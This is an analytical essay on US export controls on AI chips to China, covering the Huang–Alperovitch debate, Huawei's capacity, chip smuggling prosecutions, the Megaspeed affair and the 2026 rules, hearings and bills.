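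DeepSeek is a poor test of the controls. It reported that it trained V3, the model that first drew wide attention to it, on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Some accounts say DeepSeek used H100s that were not yet restricted, but the United States restricted the H100 in 2022, before Nvidia had shipped many. DeepSeek's success is therefore better evidence of what a very good team could do with legal chips nearly as fast as the best than of how such a team would do without them. According to McGuire, DeepSeek again named compute as a constraint in its December 2025 technical paper for V3.2.

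Huang thinks China already has enough computing capacity. He told Patel that Anthropic had trained Claude Mythos Preview, a model it restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, on a "fairly mundane" amount of capacity, and that such capacity is abundant in China. If he is right, the controls cannot keep China from training a similar model. Patel answered that compute has no single threshold, because having more of it makes it possible to train a better model sooner and run more copies, and a million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. Huang did not really answer this. He later said that the United States has a hundred times as much compute as anywhere else. If he meant this literally, China would have about 1% of the American total.

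Other estimates of the gap are smaller. Patel said China could produce about a tenth of America's computing power. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the capacity of the AI supercomputers they identified and China about 15%, though they had data on only a small part of the world's total. China's share in that estimate includes machines already installed, many with Nvidia chips, so it can be much higher than Huawei's share of new production.

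Prices in China are better evidence of scarcity than either side's statements, because buyers with all the chips they need would not pay what sellers were asking. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that by the end of October 2026 sellers there were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with the banned Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan.

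### What Beijing did when it could buy

Beijing could have eased the shortage by letting companies buy more American chips, but it mostly chose not to. After Washington allowed H20 sales again in the summer of 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip. The Financial Times reported that they were partly reacting to Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, who had talked of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The newspaper also reported that in September China's internet regulator told the country's largest technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed for China.

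McGuire thought that China's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to win better chips. His prediction has not held up well, because Beijing also restricted the H200 after Trump offered it in December 2025. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). James reported that when deliveries began in August, each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. Several large internet companies have since received about 10,000 H200s each. Beijing may still be holding out for Blackwell, but it has given up a lot of computing power by waiting.

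A stock of 600,000 H200s is reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, though Nvidia's accounts make that number doubtful. If it is right, the chips could provide as much compute as 1 million to 1.8 million 910Cs. By turning them away, Beijing would be giving up at least as much compute as McGuire's median estimate for Huawei's total 2026 production.

Chinese officials seem to treat training models and running them differently. The Information reported in July that they had told companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in all, and should favour Chinese processors for running finished models. This fits Alperovitch's prediction that China would use Nvidia's chips only until it could replace them, though he did not foresee that Beijing would reject so many of them while its own companies were short of chips.

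These decisions also count against the simplest form of Huang's argument. This year it has mainly been Beijing, rather than Washington, that has kept the H200 from competing with Huawei. Huang could plausibly answer that Beijing can do this only because earlier bans gave Huawei time to grow and because Washington had shown that it might cut off supply at any moment.

Chinese companies are also still ordering from Nvidia. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that the export rules allow, worth more than $35 billion at list prices. That is almost three times Huawei's expected AI chip revenue for the year. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* are very unlikely to be counting such cards, and Huang seems to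 leave them out too when he talks of a conceded market. These are orders, however, and Beijing could still block the deliveries.

### The machines that make the chips

The most important chipmaking machines that Alperovitch wants to keep from China are lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines can print the finest details in one pass, and China cannot buy them. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a longer wavelength, but a factory can still make 7-nanometre chips with them by printing a layer in several passes, which costs more and ruins more chips. Huawei's chips are made this way in China. Alperovitch said that nobody should have been surprised, since TSMC had shown in 2019 that it was possible. He wants the controls to cover DUV machines too.

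According to his testimony, China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $10.7 billion in 2016 to a record $51.1 billion in 2025, while the American share fell from 23% to 9%. He concludes that the United States cannot close this route alone and has to bring in the Netherlands and Japan, pressuring them if necessary. One tool is the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with American technology.

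Huang's side can read the same figures as proof that the controls backfired, since China bought nearly five times as much equipment and most of the extra money went to America's competitors. But China's purchases from the US still grew, from about $2.5 billion to $4.6 billion, and machines that American companies build in Singapore and Malaysia may not be counted in the US share. The period also starts six years before the 2022 controls, so the controls cannot explain the whole change. Some of the recent buying was probably stockpiling by companies that expected tighter rules, in which case the threat of controls raised imports in the short run.

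ITIF (2025) took a middle position. It argued that chip bans hasten China's rise, but that allied controls on advanced chipmaking equipment are a far more effective way to slow it. Allowing chip sales while restricting equipment would make it harder for Huawei to produce chips and force it to compete with Nvidia for customers, so this policy is the better choice for someone mainly worried about Huawei. Alperovitch is mainly worried about Chinese AI, which Nvidia's chips would help more than Huawei's because they are better and more plentiful. Much of the disagreement over whether the controls "work" is about whether Huawei or Chinese AI is the greater threat.

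### The missing comparison

Nobody can know how large Huawei's AI business would be if Washington had never restricted Nvidia's exports. Huawei's growth since 2022 is consistent with Huang's account that the controls helped it, but it could also be explained by rising global demand for AI chips and support that Beijing would have given Huawei anyway. Nvidia's revenue grew much faster over the same years without an embargo driving it.

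Economists have measured more of the effect of export controls on American companies than on Chinese invention. A 2024 study by Crosignani and colleagues for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that American suppliers whose Chinese customers became subject to US export controls cut ties even with Chinese customers that the controls did not target. Together, these suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value. This supports Huang's claim about the cost to American business. Testing his claim about Huawei would require comparing Chinese companies or technologies that lost access to American products with similar ones that did not. That comparison is hard to make for chips because the companies under restrictions also received subsidies.

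Other industries offer a rough comparison. China developed a world-leading electric car industry even though Tesla could sell freely there and built a factory in the country, so a Chinese industry can catch up without an embargo. Tight restrictions on advanced lithography since 2019 have given China a strong reason to make its own machines, but it still depends on foreign suppliers, as Perry World House noted. The restrictions have not brought quick success, although seven years is a short time to copy the most complicated machine in the industry.

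## Smuggling records and hearings: where the chips went and how Washington responded

Beijing has turned away many of the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies could have bought legally, but smugglers have brought in others. Court records are the best evidence of how they did it. In his April 2026 testimony, Alperovitch described three cases prosecuted in the United States as part of a "systemic, well-resourced effort" to divert AI technology to China. The cases range in value from a few million dollars to about $2.5 billion.

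### The prosecutions

The smallest case centres on Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that never handled any real estate. The Department of Justice alleges that four people used it as a front to buy Nvidia chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. They allegedly shipped 400 A100s and received nearly $4 million from China. Fortune (2025) reported that law enforcement stopped two further shipments. Prosecutors charged the four in November 2025. The A100 is an old chip, so the 400 together have about as much processing power as 126 H200s, enough to fill 16 servers.

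Operation Gatekeeper, the Texas investigation, involved newer chips and much more money. Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, though less than that may have got through. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, with sentencing due in February 2026. Prosecutors also charged two other men and allege that workers for one of them removed Nvidia's labels in American warehouses, relabelled the chips with an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", and prepared them for export as generic computer parts.

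The third case involves Super Micro Computer, or Supermicro, a California company that builds servers with Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, along with a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. The three allegedly had a Southeast Asian company order servers as if for its own use, repackage them in unmarked boxes and send them to China.

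Alperovitch told the committee that the co-founder was charged with diverting about $2.5 billion in servers. But according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, $2.5 billion is what the Southeast Asian company bought in 2024 and 2025. The only amount prosecutors specifically say reached China is at least $510 million, between late April and mid-May 2025. That is still a lot of computing power, roughly 8,500 to 13,000 chips at $40,000 to $60,000 each, including each chip's share of the server. By comparison, several of China's largest internet companies have each legally received about 10,000 H200s this year.

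The group allegedly set up thousands of non-working replicas to hide the fact that the servers were missing. Supermicro's auditors inspected some of the replicas in August 2025. The broker, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, later helped prepare some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection. A security camera recorded him using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). He will be sentenced in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the Taiwan manager has not appeared in court, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw's trial has reportedly moved from November to March 2027, though the only source for the new date is Ron Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer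 Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026), from a small business site. Supermicro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

More cases have followed Alperovitch's testimony. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Supermicro, with illegally exporting AI servers to China, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). In October, U.S. federal agents arrested the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026).

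The American cases add up to about $3 billion, even counting everything that Supermicro's customer bought. Nvidia's open sales to Chinese customers came to almost $45 billion over the two fiscal years to January 2026. But the case total leaves out any smuggling that prosecutors haven't uncovered. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to settle how well the controls work.

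Alperovitch also treats the smuggling as something "China" is doing to win the race. In the two larger cases, the Justice Department describes brokers and Chinese customers but does not accuse the Chinese government of directing them. Companies short of computing power would have a reason to buy smuggled chips regardless of what Beijing wanted.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore, may have received more chips than any of these smugglers handled. Its case is harder to judge because it bought chips openly and some of what it did with them may have been legal. Chris McGuire tells its history in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), relying largely on New York Times reporting.

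In October 2023 the Commerce Department extended its licence requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. About three weeks later, Megaspeed's ownership passed from an executive's holding company to a newly formed Singapore company. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a large commitment from Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent billions on AI chips. The sellers needed no licence because Megaspeed was nominally Singaporean.

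If a company headquartered in China controlled Megaspeed, the sales needed licences even if every chip stayed in Southeast Asia. If Megaspeed sent restricted chips to China without a licence, that was illegal whoever owned it. But a genuinely Singaporean company could generally rent chips to Alibaba from a data centre outside China, at least until the new rule of November 2026.

In a post on X on 9 November 2026, Alperovitch called Megaspeed "very clearly a Chinese shell company" that had illicitly funnelled billions of dollars of compute to Chinese AI labs. He alleged that it did so "almost certainly" with Huang's "full awareness and support". His only support for this allegation in the post was the argument that Huang is too intelligent not to have known. Alperovitch was replying to the investor Gavin Baker, who had written that Huang would never knowingly disadvantage America. Baker also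 quoted Nvidia's board, which said it had found no reason to believe national security was compromised but had opened an independent investigation.

Huang resigned three days later, after reports about his connection to the Megaspeed executive. US officials reportedly suspect the executive of ties to Chinese intelligence, but nobody has proved this. Huang was back in charge by the time he answered questions from House committees on 1 December and the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December.

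Huang told the senators in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China." He also said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips "to any customer it believed was diverting" them. These statements are about beliefs and leave open whether Megaspeed diverted chips. US export rules define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, which investigators can infer if someone deliberately avoided the facts. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, seemed to mean something similar when he accused Huang of "willful blindness" in CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks* (2026).

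Huang told the House that he did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made or why it stopped selling, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). He said Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, was responsible for export compliance. The committee's Republican majority wrote this summary, which is plainly hostile to Huang. Still, it is surprising that he could not answer after nearly a month to prepare.

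Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025. If so, the company had some concern about Megaspeed more than a year before the scandal, though the listing does not show what it was. McGuire notes that Megaspeed kept receiving chips from Nvidia's other customers. One possible supplier is Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on a US trade blacklist. American companies can sell AI chips to Aivres without a licence because the controls do not cover sales to Chinese firms inside the United States.

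Nobody has said publicly how many chips Megaspeed received or how many went to China. McGuire thought the hearings needed above all to establish these numbers, but they did not. A Justice Department official told Mollman and Feldman (2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*) that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. One Republican senator has demanded letters from the Commerce Department that would show what it had told Nvidia (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*).

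### Rockets, chips and the Chinese army

Diversion would matter less if chips could not help the Chinese military. Alperovitch assumes that they can when he compares selling them to China with selling rockets to the Soviets in 1962. Huang rejects comparisons between chips and weapons. AI chips do have far more civilian uses than rockets, but rockets were also dual-use, since the missile that launched Sputnik was designed to carry a nuclear warhead. The comparison is also weak because the Soviet Union already had excellent rockets in 1962, while China's AI chips are well behind Nvidia's. But this difference helps Alperovitch's case, because China would gain more from the trade than Moscow would have.

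Huang used to be confident that China was not using American chips to train its weapons, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026). On 1 December he told the House only that he was not aware of the Chinese military using Nvidia chips and that he would defer to the government on military uses.

There is public evidence that the Chinese military has used Nvidia chips. For *Silicon Twist* (2022), researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined Chinese military purchasing records from 2020. They could identify 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies, including Nvidia. Those purchases came before the controls, but in January 2024 Reuters found tender documents showing that Chinese military bodies, state research institutes and universities had bought restricted Nvidia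 chips after the ban. The buyers included the Harbin Institute of Technology, which the United States had blacklisted for trying to obtain American goods for the military.

These documents contradict Huang's argument that the Chinese military would avoid American chips, but they do not show that it depends on them, because most of the purchases were very small. Harbin bought six A100s, which would be useful for research but far too few to train a leading model. Public tenders would also miss secret purchases and any military work that a private company does on its own chips, which is what worries Alperovitch.

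### Enforcing the controls

Alperovitch sees smuggling as proof that Chinese companies badly want the chips, rather than proof that export controls do not work. He thinks Washington should enforce the rules better. Huang conceded to the Senate that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", although in 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion. He told the senators that most of the problem lies beyond Nvidia's direct customers. Nvidia sells chips to server makers, which sell servers to data centres, which may rent them to someone else.

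Alperovitch wants the government to use civil penalties more, because criminal cases are slow and require more proof. A company could face fines, lose its export privileges or be barred from government contracts even if prosecutors could not convict anyone. The law already allows civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction, which would be more than $1 billion for the $510 million of Supermicro servers. His proposal therefore depends mainly on whether officials are willing to impose such large fines.

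He also wants chips to report where they are. In one method, a server at a known location sends the chip a coded message and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so the round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler could delay the reply, but that would only make the chip seem farther away. Alperovitch says his own design needs no GPS receiver and would not let anyone switch chips off. Such a check should have exposed the Supermicro scheme, because a replica server has no working chip to reply.

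Nvidia has moved partway towards this idea. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips should have no kill switches or backdoors. Chinese regulators had just summoned the company over possible tracking features in the H20, so location checks also risked giving Beijing a reason to reject its products. Nvidia has since developed Fleet Intelligence, software that helps verify a chip's identity and location. Huang told senators that it was already in use but that some customers and countries might not accept it. Smugglers are the least likely to agree to voluntary checks, which is a good argument for making them compulsory.

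Location checks would not stop a Chinese company from remotely renting chips that stay where they are supposed to be. Alperovitch therefore wants cloud companies to verify their customers, as banks do. His example is ByteDance, which planned to use Blackwell chips in Malaysia through a Singapore cloud company. The customer checks are meant to keep Chinese AI companies behind. The military case for them is weaker, because Alperovitch himself has said that Chinese agencies cannot run classified work on rented servers in Malaysia.

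ITIF fears that broad restrictions would help Chinese chip companies and prefers targeted enforcement, so it has no obvious reason to oppose the prosecutions. A prosecution affects the people who broke the law, while a licence requirement for a whole country also delays honest buyers. But targeted enforcement depends on knowing whom to target, and Megaspeed passed as an ordinary Singaporean customer long enough to buy billions of dollars of chips.

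### Washington in early December 2026

The administration chose broader limits. Its rule of 16 November requires a licence to export AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It also bans Chinese companies from renting large quantities of chips they are not allowed to buy, and tries to stop Chinese shell companies from having AI chips made at TSMC and Samsung. The rental limit addresses the same problem as Alperovitch's customer checks. To comply, cloud companies will have to know who their customers are.

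Under this rule, the companies that supplied Megaspeed and Supermicro's Southeast Asian customer would have needed licences, and officials could have asked who the real buyers were. The rule would have done much less to stop Operation Gatekeeper, where the smugglers falsified the paperwork. McGuire called it "a positive step" but said more work was needed. He still describes sales to Chinese firms inside the United States as a loophole, so Aivres could remain a source of chips. The harm that ITIF warns about will depend on how quickly officials process licences. Huawei may struggle to exploit any delays in the short run because it cannot meet its existing demand.

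Both parties attacked Huang at the Senate hearing. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, saying that if advanced chips were going to China, the door "must be slammed shut", and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accusing Huang of lying to justify his sales there. Huang said that until recently he had not seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough. Nvidia has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice-president of global intelligence, and its board has a new committee on national security and export controls.

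He has not given up his main argument. He told the senators that America should get the most advanced chips first, but that older ones should be able to compete abroad if the government allows it. Katie Britt, a Republican, called this "totally unacceptable". A White House spokesman said the administration had been "very consistent" in reserving America's most advanced chips for American companies. That is hard to reconcile with its decision a year earlier to license the H200, unless "most advanced" means only the newest generation. The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

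Alperovitch supports three bills that would put more of these controls into law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved one of them, the AI Overwatch Act, in January 2026. McGuire says it would restrict sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. By that description, it would not end licences for the H200. Another, the MATCH Act, would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. In April, Alperovitch called it "a strong step forward" but asked for wider limits on older lithography machines. McGuire says the bill would now ban exports to China of all immersion machines made by the Dutch company ASML. On 5 December, McGuire expected Congress to pass both bills by the end of the year.

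The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require exporters to build location verification into controlled chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced it by the time Alperovitch testified in April. He described it as an investigative tool that would show exporters, and possibly BIS, where chips were being used.
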